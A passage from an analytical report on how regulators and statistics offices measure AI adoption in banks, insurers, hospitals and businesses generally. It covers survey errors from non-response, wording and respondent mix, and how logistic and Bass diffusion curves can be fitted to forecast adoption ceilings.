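The EBA publishes the names of the banks, so anyone can check how much the group changes. The lists for spring and autumn 2025 contain the same 85 banks, a few of them under new names. In the spring 2026 list, published in the EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), one Lithuanian bank dropped out and a Baltic subsidiary of the Swedish group SEB joined. Hellenic Bank of Cyprus is also missing, but only because it merged into Eurobank, which answered in its place. The questionnaire is therefore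 effectively a panel, although the EBA adjusts the sample when a bank closes or restructures.

This survey has the best design of any discussed so far for measuring how fast AI is spreading. The share changes only when banks change their answers, and each bank accounts for 1.2 percentage points. The survey also runs four times as often as the UK one. The EBA began collecting data on general-purpose AI (the EU's term for systems built on foundation models, including chatbots) in September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. The UK regulators first published figures on foundation models in November 2024.

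The 85 banks are not a random sample, and they are not fully independent. The questionnaire goes to two or three banks in most countries and six or seven in the largest. Some belong to the same group, such as Erste Group of Austria and its Czech, Slovak and Romanian subsidiaries, which all answer separately. If Erste gave the whole group a new AI assistant, four of the 85 answers could change at once, a shift of nearly five percentage points.

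### A share of 92%, and then no share at all

The EBA describes a steady rise in AI in its series on banks' use of new technologies, which runs from 2020 to 2025. In the spring 2025 wave, banks marked each technology as in use, pilot testing, under development, under discussion, or no activity. AI and general-purpose AI had separate rows.

This question is much more useful to a forecaster than a plain yes or no, because the answers show firms on their way to adoption. In its *Special topic* chapter on AI, published in late 2024, the EBA noted that few banks were still piloting AI compared with 2022, because most had moved on to using it in their ordinary systems. When firms move from pilots to regular use and no others start pilots, the share of users is about to level off.

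The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (September 2025) reported that 92% of banks used AI and the remaining 8% were testing it or discussing possible uses. In a panel of 85, that is about 78 banks and seven banks respectively. The ceiling on the share of large EU banks using AI therefore looks close to 100%, and they had nearly reached it by 2025.

The EBA's 92% and the ECB's "over 85%" describe overlapping groups of large banks, and the higher figure is the earlier one. The EBA's group includes banks from countries outside the euro, such as Sweden and Poland. The definitions probably differ too, since the EBA takes a broad view of AI and its 2024 chapter lists regression analysis among the AI methods that banks use. Whatever the explanation, a gap of up to seven points between two good sources suggests that such shares can be known only roughly.

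After spring 2025 the series stops. The EBA kept asking about AI, but it changed the questions.

| Wave | What banks told the EBA about AI | Overall shares the EBA published |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Methods and uses, including general-purpose AI | About 40% using general-purpose AI |
| Spring 2025 | Stage reached with AI and with general-purpose AI; type of AI for each use | 92% using AI; 55% using general-purpose or agentic AI in dealings with consumers |
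| Autumn 2025 | Number of outside suppliers for each use; reasons for using them; difficulties in managing the dependence | None |
| Spring 2026 | Techniques for each of 19 uses; origin of the systems; where they run | None |

The booklets for the last two waves include charts comparing earlier and current answers on topics such as return on equity and cyberattacks. The AI questions have no such charts because there were no earlier answers to compare. The change makes sense from the EBA's side. Once every bank in the panel is using AI or about to, supervisors learn little by asking whether they use it, and they worry more about dependence on suppliers. But the series ends before forecasters can see whether the last seven banks started using AI.

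The spring 2026 grid could become more useful for forecasting if the EBA repeats it. For each of 19 uses, such as real-time fraud detection, credit scoring and customer chatbots, banks ticked the techniques they apply, from supervised learning (training a model on past examples with known outcomes) to agentic AI, or "not used". Two waves would give 19 separate adoption rates for an almost unchanging set of banks, and most of those rates are presumably far from their ceilings. No other financial survey described here is nearly as detailed.

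The grid can't be linked to the spring 2025 wave, though. In 2025, banks chose only between "AI", "general-purpose AI" and "not used" for each purpose. The 2026 survey also split "optimisation of internal processes" into three lines (document processing, workflow, and maintenance of IT systems or cash machines) and divided up client profiling. The 19 shares can't be added up to an overall figure either. If 70% of banks use AI against fraud and 60% use it in chatbots, then anywhere from 70% to 100% use it for at least one of the two. The EBA could calculate the true figure from the individual answers, but readers of the charts can work out only the minimum.

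### How fast general-purpose AI spread, and a doubt about the answer

The EBA's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast banks are adopting general-purpose AI. In 2024 around 40% of banks used it, although elsewhere in the same chapter the EBA says that about a third had put it to work in at least one use. In 2025, 55% used general-purpose or agentic AI in processes that deal with consumers. Agentic AI, as the EBA defines it, runs on large language models, so it is a form of general-purpose AI. Since the 55% covers only consumer processes, it is a minimum for the share of banks using general-purpose AI for any purpose in 2025. That share must have risen by at least 15 points in about a year, or by more than 20 if the lower 2024 figure is right.

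That works only if the banks understood the question as the EBA meant it, and it seems some did not. The most common consumer-facing use they reported was the detection and notification of fraudulent or suspicious activity. But in the ECB's workshops a few months later, none of the ten banks with AI fraud detection used generative AI for it.

Two explanations could reconcile these findings. A bank might use an older model to spot suspicious payments and a chatbot to tell customers about them, and tick the box because of the chatbot. Or some banks may have ticked it for their ordinary fraud models, in which case the 55% is too high. The workshops can't settle the question, because ten banks are only about a quarter of the large banks that use AI against fraud. A fixed panel protects against changes in who answers, but not against banks misreading a question. If the wording is new every time,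 banks also can't correct a misreading in a later survey.

### Four kinds of American insurer, one wave each

In the United States, the states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Between 2022 and 2025 the NAIC published surveys of AI and machine learning in four lines of business. The participating states used their legal powers to examine insurers, so companies could not ignore the questions. The surveys concentrated on larger insurers.

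| Line of business | Published | Insurers answering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 2022 | 193 | 88% used AI, planned to, or planned to explore it |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70%, same measure |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58%, same measure |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% already using it |

These surveys cover different companies selling different products, and each product line was surveyed only once, so they can't show how fast AI is spreading. The figures, in order of publication, fall by 30 points and then recover, but this reflects differences between product lines, not changes in AI use over time.

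The surveys do show which lines of insurance lagged. Car insurers had obvious uses for machine learning in pricing and claims, with millions of similar policies and plenty of accidents to learn from. Life insurers may wait decades for a claim on a policy, which probably explains part of the 30-point gap. The measure is very loose because it includes companies that only "planned to explore" AI, so the 58% for life insurance is weak evidence of how many life insurers had a working system. The health figure is much firmer because it counts only current users.

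Because responses were compulsory, the NAIC also avoided the low response rates of the voluntary UK surveys. Its percentages cover nearly all the larger insurers in the participating states, so they are a good baseline for a second survey of the same lines of insurance. Repeating the car survey with unchanged wording would help a forecaster more than surveying a fifth line.

Europe has two surveys of AI use in insurance that can be roughly compared, both by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA). Its 2018 review of data use in motor and health insurance found that 31% of firms already used AI or machine learning and another 24% were still testing ideas. Its 2023 survey of digitalisation found that 50% of insurers used AI in non-life business and 24% in life business. The higher non-life share in 2023 is consistent with growth, but the earlier review covered only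 two products and included intermediaries as well as insurers, so the difference cannot be used to calculate an annual growth rate. The gap between life and non-life is more reliable, because it comes from a single survey and matches the order found in the United States.

### Hospitals: one rise and a very large gap

The health sector comes closer to having a proper series. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys US hospitals about their information technology each year. The US government's health IT office uses the answers to estimate how many hospitals use predictive AI, meaning models that run inside the electronic record and estimate, for instance, which patients are likely to deteriorate. Participation is voluntary, but more than 2,000 hospitals reply, and the office weights the answers to represent all non-federal general acute-care hospitals. It can do this because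 it has a list of every hospital, whereas the UK regulators had no equivalent list for their open call.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI was 66% in 2023 and 71% in 2024. The question and the population stayed the same, so a rise of about five points a year is believable. The UK finance figures rose much faster, partly because the definition widened.

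Differences in AI use between kinds of hospital are far larger than a year's growth in use. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Small and rural hospitals were also less likely to use it. Many small rural hospitals are also independent, so these gaps should not be added together.

Predictive AI is used by 86% of system hospitals and 37% of independent ones. For these shares to average 71%, about 69% of hospitals must belong to systems. If every system hospital adopted predictive AI and the independents stayed where they were, the national share would be about 80%, so any growth beyond that has to come from independent hospitals. A single curve fitted to the national total would miss this because it would average a group close to full adoption with one that has barely passed a third.

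Whether independent hospitals follow may depend more on their records software supplier than on their own enthusiasm. Most hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from their electronic records supplier, and a small hospital with no data scientists can become an "adopter" when its supplier adds a model to the standard package. The share of hospitals using predictive AI could therefore jump whenever a supplier releases a model this way. This also makes breadth a weak sign of commitment, for the same reason as in finance. How hospitals use the models is more informative. Between 2023 and 2024, among hospitals that used any predictive AI, its use for billing rose by 25 points and its use for scheduling rose by 16, so depth in administrative work was growing several times as fast as breadth.

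### Energy, water, transport and communications

No regulator of energy, water, transport or communications in the UK, the EU or the US appears to publish a repeated survey of AI use among the firms it oversees. These sectors have nothing comparable to the UK finance series or the ECB's returns, so regulators' own data can't be used to estimate how fast AI use will spread in them or where it will level off.

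Regulators in the sectors with little data publish material on AI that doesn't measure adoption. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, issued guidance in 2025 on what it expects of companies using AI, but the guidance doesn't count how many do. In the US, a presidential order of October 2023 required federal agencies to assess the risks of AI in each critical sector every year. Those assessments might have grown into a series, although they didn't cover how many operators had adopted AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

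Adoption figures from finance would probably be a misleading basis for forecasts in sectors with little data. Banks and insurers run on records of past transactions, which machine learning needs, and they had been building predictive models for decades before anyone surveyed them about AI. A water company has pumps, pipes and treatment works that last for generations, and it may have few sensors on them. Its office staff could take up a writing assistant as fast as a bank's, but AI would probably reach its control room more slowly. If a regulator asked only whether the company "uses AI", the answer would not distinguish between the two.

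Official statistics offices ask businesses in these industries about AI as part of their general surveys, but those samples contain few of the large operators that make a sector critical. A regulator could easily do better. England and Wales, for example, have fewer than 20 regional water companies, so a regulator could survey them all with one letter to each. With so few companies, the share using AI would be almost useless, since a single company would change it by more than five percentage points. The letter would need to ask which systems each company runs, what those systems control, and who supplies them.

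## Sampling and self-report errors, and the check from official business surveys

The Bank of England and the FCA rely on firms that volunteer to respond, and a regulator starting a survey in energy or transport would probably do the same. Several errors make the published percentage differ from the actual share of firms using AI. Readers can calculate the size of some of these errors from the published totals, but the evidence on the rest is only indirect and includes governments' general business surveys.

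### Chance alone is worth five to eleven points

Even an unbiased survey gives a slightly different result each time because it reaches different firms. The margin of error is usually set so that 19 out of 20 surveys give a result within that margin of the true share of firms that use AI. For a random sample from a large industry, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of answering firms that use AI and n is the number of answers.

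If the UK regulators had picked their respondents at random, the margins of error would be about 11 percentage points in 2022 (58% of 71 firms), eight in 2024 (75% of 118) and five in 2026 (86% of 196).

The margins are wider for changes, because both ends of a change are uncertain. The rise of 17 points from 2022 to 2024 has a margin of about 14, and the rise of 11 points from 2024 to 2026 has a margin of about nine. Both rises are therefore probably real, but only just, and the earlier one could have been as small as three points or as large as 31. (These margins assume that different firms answered each time. If many of the same firms answered, the margins would be smaller.)

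It is even harder to tell whether adoption is slowing down. The second rise was six points smaller than the first, but the margin of error on that difference is about 20 points, so AI use among these firms could have been speeding up.

Sampling error is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it. It shrinks as more firms answer, which can make a large voluntary survey look more accurate than it is. The 2026 wave has the smallest margin of error of the three, but the formula for that margin assumes random selection, and the firms chose whether to take part.

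### The firms that did not answer

Non-response bias has a simple formula:

bias = share of firms that did not answer × (share using AI among firms that answered − share using AI among firms that did not)

In 2022 the regulators sent the questionnaire to 168 firms, and 97 of them (58%) did not reply. About 41 of the 71 that replied, also 58%, used machine learning. If only 30% of the firms that did not reply used it, the gap between the two groups would be 28 points. The survey would then overstate the share among all invited firms by 58% of that gap, or 16 points, and the true share would be 42%.

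Nobody knows whether 30% is right. The answers are consistent with anywhere from 24% to 82% of the 168 firms using machine learning. The low figure assumes that none of the 97 firms that did not respond used it, leaving 41 users, and the high figure assumes that all 97 did, making 138.

That range is 58 points wide because its width always equals the non-response rate, which is therefore a quick guide to how wrong a voluntary survey could be. For the Bank's own list in 2022, where 70% of firms replied, the range is 30 points wide. For the FCA's list, where 21% replied, it is 79 points wide, so the answers give almost no information about those firms without some assumption about the ones that did not reply. A 30-point gap between firms that answered and firms that did not would add nine points to the Bank's figure and 24 to the FCA's.

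The low response from the FCA's list matters even if the firms that did not respond were like those that did on the same list. The regulators did not publish how many of the 41 users came from each list, but if 33 were among the Bank's 51 respondents and eight among the FCA's 20, weighting each list by its share of the 168 invited firms would lower the share using machine learning from 58% to 51%.

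Firms that did not respond probably used AI less than those that did, as the regulators suspected. Smaller firms have fewer staff to deal with optional questionnaires, and they use AI less. Non-response could also have lowered the adoption figure, because no small fintech firms or start-ups answered in 2022, and some of them were surely built around machine learning. The form also took heavy users more work to complete, since it asked them to count their applications by stage of development. But start-ups are a small part of the FCA's list, which also covered brokers, motor finance providers and debt administrators, so non-response most likely raised the figure overall.

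The number of non-users barely changed between waves, which is another reason for suspicion. About 30 respondents were not using AI in 2022 (ten of them were developing it), about 30 in 2024, and about 27 in 2026, while the number of users rose from 41 to roughly 88 and then 169. The total number of answers almost tripled, and nearly all the additional answers came from firms using AI. AI may have spread just fast enough to keep the number of non-users level. Alternatively, a few dozen non-users may reply however many firms the regulators approach, and the percentage may be rising because the regulators are reaching more users.

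The 2022 method of finding the extremes doesn't work for the 2026 open call, because there is no count of the firms that saw it but didn't respond. If, hypothetically, 2,000 firms had seen the call, the 169 users and 27 non-users who responded would be consistent with any share of AI users from 8% to 99%.

The 27 non-users are also the only source of information in the 2026 wave about which firms lag and why. Even if they are typical of non-users, any percentage calculated from them has a margin of error of up to 19 percentage points. Splitting them among six types of firm, as in the 2024 report, would leave about four or five in each.

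### A different blend of the same firms

As with the made-up insurers, a different mix of respondents can change the UK total even if each group's rate of AI use stays the same. In 2024, 94% of international banks used AI, against 57% of market infrastructure, payments and similar firms. At those rates, a hypothetical survey of 100 firms from each group would find 151 users among 200 firms, or about 75%. If the next survey had 156 international banks and 44 infrastructure firms, with the same rates of use, it would find 86%. These two totals match the regulators' figures for 2024 and 2026.

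The actual respondents were more varied, and accounting for this gives a smaller effect. In 2024 about 95% of insurers and international banks used AI, compared with about two thirds of other respondents, so each increase of ten percentage points in the two groups' share of respondents would raise the overall share using AI by about three points. The two groups would have had to grow from 31% to about 69% of respondents for the change in mix alone to raise overall use from 75% to 86%.

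In a survey open to every firm, the mix of respondents seems very unlikely to stay the same between waves. A change in the mix could plausibly have moved the 2026 total by a few points, and nobody outside the regulators can tell in which direction. The regulators could easily remove this error by applying the same sector weights to every wave, so that insurers, for instance, always made up the same share of the total. That would not deal with non-response within a sector.

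### What firms know, and what they tell a supervisor

A firm might exaggerate its use of AI to look modern. ECB researchers found that firms tend to invest in AI when their competitors do, according to *Intense AI Use Still Rare Among Euro Zone Firms, ECB Researchers Find*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. A firm that feels behind could be tempted to call an ordinary statistical tool AI. But the UK regulators publish only anonymous totals, so a firm gets no publicity from overstating its use to them.

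Firms also have a reason to play down their AI, because a supervisor who hears about a system can ask how the firm tests it. This should affect answers to the yes-or-no question less than counts of systems and ratings of how much they matter. The share of systems that firms rated as high materiality fell from 16% in 2024 to about 7% in 2026. That fall is consistent with firms trying to avoid scrutiny, but there is no direct evidence that this caused it. Testing for it would require comparing survey answers with what supervisors find when they inspect the same firms, and the regulators don't appear to have published such a comparison.

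Some of the answers suggest that firms are fairly candid. In 2024, 46% of those using or planning to use AI told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used. In 2026, 94% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire had AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carried out ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Firms trying to impress their supervisor would presumably have claimed to monitor or review their systems too.

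Ignorance is probably a bigger source of error than dishonesty. If only half of firms review their AI systems periodically, many of the others may not know how many they have. Software suppliers can add AI to a product that a firm already uses, and the person who fills in the survey may not know about it. In 2024 firms put these embedded or "hidden" models among the three risks they expected to grow most over the following three years. Underreporting is likely to be greatest in departments that buy most of their software. In human resources, suppliers provided 65% of the AI that firms reported, which excludes any systems the firms didn't know about. Hidden AI makes surveys understate both how many firms use AI and how much they use.

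Staff also use AI that their employers have not approved or don't know about. The best British evidence comes from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Its *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports that 55% of employed and self-employed people used AI for work or education in mid-2026, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff said they used any AI technology. The ONS suggests that employees may be using AI tools on their own initiative.

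Part of this 20-point gap comes from the questions, since people could count AI they used for a course. But the two figures are further apart than they look, because one employee with a chatbot makes a firm a user in the loosest sense. If 55% of workers used AI and were spread evenly across firms, the chance that a ten-person firm had no users would be 0.45^10, or about one in 3,000. These workers are not spread evenly, and many building firms may have none. Still, if "the firm uses AI" meant "somebody at the firm uses AI", the share of firms using AI would be far above 35% and might be close to 100%.

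The answer therefore depends on who fills in the form. A compliance officer working from a list of approved systems leaves out the chatbots that staff use unofficially, while a chief executive who uses a chatbot every morning will probably report that the firm uses AI. The UK finance surveys are addressed to firms, and their published totals don't show who answered. The ONS found that large businesses were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI, which is a problem for surveys of finance because large firms matter most there.

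Payment records avoid these problems because nobody has to remember or admit anything. The US company Ramp counts a business as using AI in a given month if it paid for an AI product or service. By that measure, *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of businesses used AI in September 2026. But the records cover only the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's own transaction data, which are not a random sample of American firms, and they miss free tools. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), apparently using the same data, describes adoption as more than half of "all businesses". The US Census Bureau's figure for the same weeks was less than half as high.

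### Surveys that start from a list of every business

Government statisticians draw a sample from a register of businesses and weight the answers so that each firm size and industry counts in proportion to its actual number of businesses. This deals with the changing mix of firms, but many firms still don't reply. In June 2026 the ONS got replies from 38,637 businesses, a response rate of 26.7%, below the 42% that the UK financial regulators got in 2022. By the same arithmetic as before, and ignoring the weights, the true share behind the ONS's 35% could be anywhere from 9% to 83%.

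The ONS figure is still more trustworthy, because its survey covers finances, staff, prices and trade, with only some questions on AI. Firms decide whether to answer for reasons that have little to do with AI, so those that reply and those that don't probably use it to a similar extent. A survey called "artificial intelligence in UK financial services" puts off firms that have none. Non-response bias is the non-response rate multiplied by the difference between respondents and non-respondents, and a general survey keeps that difference small.

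The UK government has a separate telephone survey on AI, in which interviewers approach firms instead of waiting for volunteers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it, and DSIT's *AI Adoption Research Report* found that 16% of businesses used AI, based on 3,500 interviews between February and May 2025. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published a second wave in October 2026, based on 3,503 interviews with a representative sample between January and April, and the share had doubled to 32%. The margin of error for samples this large is one or two percentage points, so chance can't explain the increase.

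The 32% is also close to the ONS's June 2026 results of 28% for businesses with fewer than ten staff and 35% for larger ones. The two surveys used different methods and questions, yet both found that about three in ten UK businesses used AI in the first half of 2026. This is good evidence that neither is badly wrong about the level.

The two surveys differ more on the speed of adoption. The government's figure rose by 16 points in a year, while the ONS's rose from 12% to 35% between September 2023 and June 2026, an average of about eight points a year. The ONS figures cover only businesses with ten or more staff, and growth may have sped up over the period, but forecasts based on the two surveys would be quite different.

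Both official surveys have a serious limitation as a check on the regulators' surveys. The ONS survey excludes finance and insurance, energy generation and supply, and publicly provided health care, which are among the critical sectors that supervisors worry about most. The government survey includes finance, but its published 2025 figure of 21% combines finance with real estate, so it covers letting agents as well as banks.

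### Seven points from a change of wording

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the largest and most frequent of the official surveys. It has a sample of 1.2 million businesses and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each business is surveyed once every twelve weeks. Its results also show how much a single phrase in a question can affect the answers.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A restaurant that used a chatbot to write its adverts could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "in any business function". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the measured share of businesses using AI rose gradually to about 10% under the old wording and jumped to 17% under the new one. The jump came from businesses reporting uses in marketing,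 administration and finance that they had left out before, rather than from a sudden rise in adoption.

The break was easy to see in the American data because the last survey with the old question and the first with the new one were only weeks apart. The UK financial regulators switched from asking about "machine learning" to asking about "AI" between their 2022 and 2024 reports, which were more than two years apart. If the change added seven points there too, it would account for two fifths of the 17-point rise. An estimate from American businesses in general can't be applied directly to British banks, but it makes the rise look much less certain than the sampling margins alone would suggest. The regulators could have measured the effect of the new wording by asking a few dozen firms both versions of the question in 2024.

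The question's wording can also lead readers to underestimate AI use. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of the Census figures titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. Under the new question, use rose steadily among businesses of every size, reaching 40.7% by October 2026 among those with at least 250 employees. The old question had put these large businesses at about 13%. Someone who took the 2025 dip as a sign that large firms had reached their ceiling would have been wrong about the direction and far too low on the level.

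The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share under the new wording stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tracks the Census data, gives 24.6% for the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6%.

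Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* names information and finance as the sectors with above-average AI use in the United States. The British government survey also found higher use in finance and real estate, five points above the economy as a whole in 2025. Neither source puts AI use in finance close to the levels that the regulators' respondents report.

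The same thing happens in health care. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, about two and a half times the 2026 Census share for health care and social assistance. Both figures can be correct, because most businesses in that sector are small practices and care providers, not hospitals. A hospital regulator needs the higher figure, but it would badly mislead someone planning help for family doctors.

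### Asking the boss

Executives report much higher AI use than official surveys do. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks to get a good response and aimed for representative data. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The ONS reports the national figures as about 78% for the US and 71% for the UK.

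During those same three months, 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in a business function. The executives' figure is more than four times as high. Wording is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the new Census question is already broad. Across the four countries, the kinds of AI that executives mentioned most often were text generation with large language models, visual content creation and data processing with machine learning. The ONS lists almost identical categories, but its UK figure is only about half of the executives' 71%.

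Firm size explains part of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms were more likely to use AI, so a survey that reaches more large firms, or gives them more weight, will produce a higher figure. Executives' own use of AI probably explains another part. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed used AI themselves in a typical week, and an executive who uses a chatbot at work is unlikely to say that the firm uses no AI. Their average use was only 1.5 hours a week, so a firm can be counted as an AI user on the basis of very little use.

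The ECB researchers' survey of more than 5,000 euro area firms, reported by Reuters, shows a similar pattern, with over 70% of firms using AI but only 7% using it intensely. The ONS found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used AI, and that 10% of those users, or about 4% of all such businesses, used it extensively. The two surveys therefore differ by only a few percentage points on heavy use, compared with at least 35 points on any use. Surveys may disagree so much about how many firms use AI because most of the firms they classify differently barely use it.

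### From a quarter of firms to nearly all of them

Surveys made for companies that sell AI or advise on it tend to give the highest figures. Finastra, which sells software to banks, surveyed more than 1,500 senior executives at large financial firms in 11 regions, and Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that all but 1% of the UK firms used AI. Benaich puts the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 figure for AI use at nearly nine in ten. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, and more than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

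| Source of the figure | When | Which firms, and who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | September to October 2026 | US businesses of all sizes | 24.6% |
| Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | January to April 2026 | UK businesses, by telephone | 32% |
| ONS | June 2026 | UK businesses with ten or more staff, without finance | 35% |
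| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | Executives in four countries | 69% |
| Bank of England and FCA, in DIGIT | July 2026 | 196 UK financial firms that volunteered | 86% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Nearly 90% |
| Finastra, in Computer Weekly | 2026 | Executives at large financial firms | 99% in the UK |

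All eight figures could be accurate answers to the questions that produced them. They differ mainly because of four choices, and there is a rough measure of how much most of these choices matter.

Measured adoption depends heavily on how a survey defines AI, as the Census Bureau's change from 10% to 17% shows. The ONS asks about a list of specific technologies and counts any business that uses at least one, while the UK regulators' definition of AI is broad enough to include statistical models that insurers have used for decades.

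Firm size matters about as much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same Census survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the share to 32%, because most firms are very small and the weighting gives larger employers more influence on the result.

AI use can differ greatly between sectors. In the ONS survey, 58% of information and communication businesses used AI, against 13% in construction. But the difference for finance is fairly small in official surveys, at 21% against 16% in the 2025 government survey.

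The effect of who answers is the hardest to measure, because no survey described here asked both executives and other staff the same question about the same firms. The UK gap between 71% of firms in the executive survey and 35% in the ONS survey suggests that the effect can be large, although the surveys also covered different firms.

These figures allow a rough test of Rees and Dhawan's view that firm size explains the gap between 21% in the government survey and 75% in the regulators' survey. Large firms used AI at a little over twice the rate of small ones. Doubling the 21% gives 42%, or perhaps 50% with a generous allowance. The remaining gap of at least 25 points would have to come from the real estate firms in the government's category, the regulators' wider definition, and the tendency of AI users to volunteer. Size may therefore explain only about half of the gap.

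It is also unclear what the regulators' percentage measures. An official survey can report the share of firms using AI, which suits a minister designing help for small businesses, or weight the firms by employment or assets, which is closer to what a supervisor of the whole financial system needs. The 86% counts every respondent equally, but if the 2026 respondents were like the earlier ones, large firms were heavily over-represented, so the figure is neither a true share of firms nor a weighted one.

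The official surveys support the regulators' finding that AI use has risen. Between late 2025 and autumn 2026 the share of American businesses using AI rose by seven points, and both British surveys recorded large rises up to 2026. Finance adopted AI early and is unlikely to have stood still in the meantime, so at least some of its rise from 75% to 86% is probably genuine. But most British businesses outside finance still said in 2026 that they used no AI, so the general surveys can't show how adoption changes once nearly all firms in a sector use it.

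## Fitting adoption curves to a few survey waves

Supervisors want to know when AI use will stop rising, and at what level. The usual method is to fit an S-curve to past survey figures and extrapolate. For UK finance, that means fitting it to 58%, 75% and 86%, from surveys two years apart, and ignoring for now that different firms answered each one. The curve's shape comes from a theory of why firms adopt new technology. Economists have two such theories, which differ in what they imply about the last firms to adopt.

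### Two explanations for the S

One explanation is that firms learn about a technology from firms that already use it. The economist Edwin Mansfield turned this idea into an equation in 1961, as David (2003) recounts in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. Mansfield assumed that knowledge spreads by word of mouth, like an infection. If a share P of firms has adopted, the chance that a random meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P × (1 − P), which is 0.05 when 5% of firms have adopted, 0.25 at 50%, and 0.05 again at 95%. Adoption is therefore slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, and slows again once few non-users remain.

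Paul David, an economic historian, instead assumed in 1969 that every firm knows all about the technology and adopts it when it pays. Suppose an AI claims checker costs £200,000 a year and saves £2 a claim. It pays for insurers with more than 100,000 claims a year. If the cost falls to £50,000, the threshold falls to 25,000 claims. As the cost falls, a few very large firms adopt first, then many mid-sized ones, then a few small ones, so this model also produces an S-shaped curve. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, credits David with showing that S-shaped paths reflect differences among adopters. Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* calls the learning account the epidemic model and the threshold account the probit model.

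In the epidemic model, firms that haven't adopted AI don't yet know enough about it. Each new user makes the remaining firms more likely to adopt, so the ceiling is close to 100% of the firms that could benefit, and a supervisor can speed up adoption by publicising good examples. In the probit model, these firms have calculated that AI doesn't pay. Publicity won't change that, but cheaper or better AI will, so the ceiling could stay at 85% for years and then jump when a supplier cuts its price.

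The surveys contain some evidence for both the threshold and epidemic accounts. Many non-users told the UK regulators in 2022 that machine learning was not a priority given the size or focus of their business, which seems to fit the threshold account. So do small US hospitals that become users when their records supplier adds a model to the standard package, because the cost has dropped to almost nothing. In line with the epidemic account, ECB researchers found that firms tend to invest in AI when their competitors do. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) also lists an epidemic-style study of AI and other digital technologies at over 380,000 enterprises in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Both mechanisms probably contribute, but the adoption totals can't show how much each does, since either one produces the same curve shape.

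### When it starts, how fast it goes and where it stops

The economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-curves before either explanation existed. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied American farmers' switch to hybrid seed and fitted a separate curve for each state and for smaller crop districts. Three numbers described each curve: when adoption began, how fast it went, and the level at which it stopped. Griliches (1960) reported similar patterns for corn pickers, hay balers and other farm machines.

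According to David, Griliches gave no theoretical reason for choosing that curve and used it as a convenient description. But keeping the three numbers separate let Griliches look for a different cause behind each. Breeders had to adapt the seed to local soil, climate and pests, so the starting date in an area depended on when seed companies found it worthwhile to develop a variety for it. The speed depended on how much farmers gained.

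Forecasts from AI surveys also have to separate a late start from stalled adoption. If 40% of some type of firm uses AI, that group may have started late and be climbing fast, or it may have started early and stopped. A supervisor can't distinguish the two from one wave, and the difference matters because the late starters need no help, while the others may need a cheaper product.

### The logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves

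Griliches used the logistic curve, which is still the most common choice:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here t is the date, K is the ceiling, b is the growth rate per year, t0 is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest, and exp is the exponential function. While adoption is still far below the ceiling, the share multiplies by exp(b) each year, which is growth of about 45% a year with b = 0.37.

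Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published a variant in 1969 that separates two reasons for adopting. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give it as:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the fraction of eventual adopters that have adopted by time t, and dF/dt is the speed at which that fraction grows. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which non-users adopt without any prompting from others. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the extra push from existing users. To get the share of all firms, multiply F by the ceiling, which Bass modellers call m. The solution, counting t from the launch, is:

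F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t))

Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, took typical values of about 0.003 for p and about 0.25 for q from estimates for earlier products. With those values, 0.3% of the remaining firms adopt per year at the start, and about 13% (0.003 + 0.25 × 0.5) do once half have adopted.

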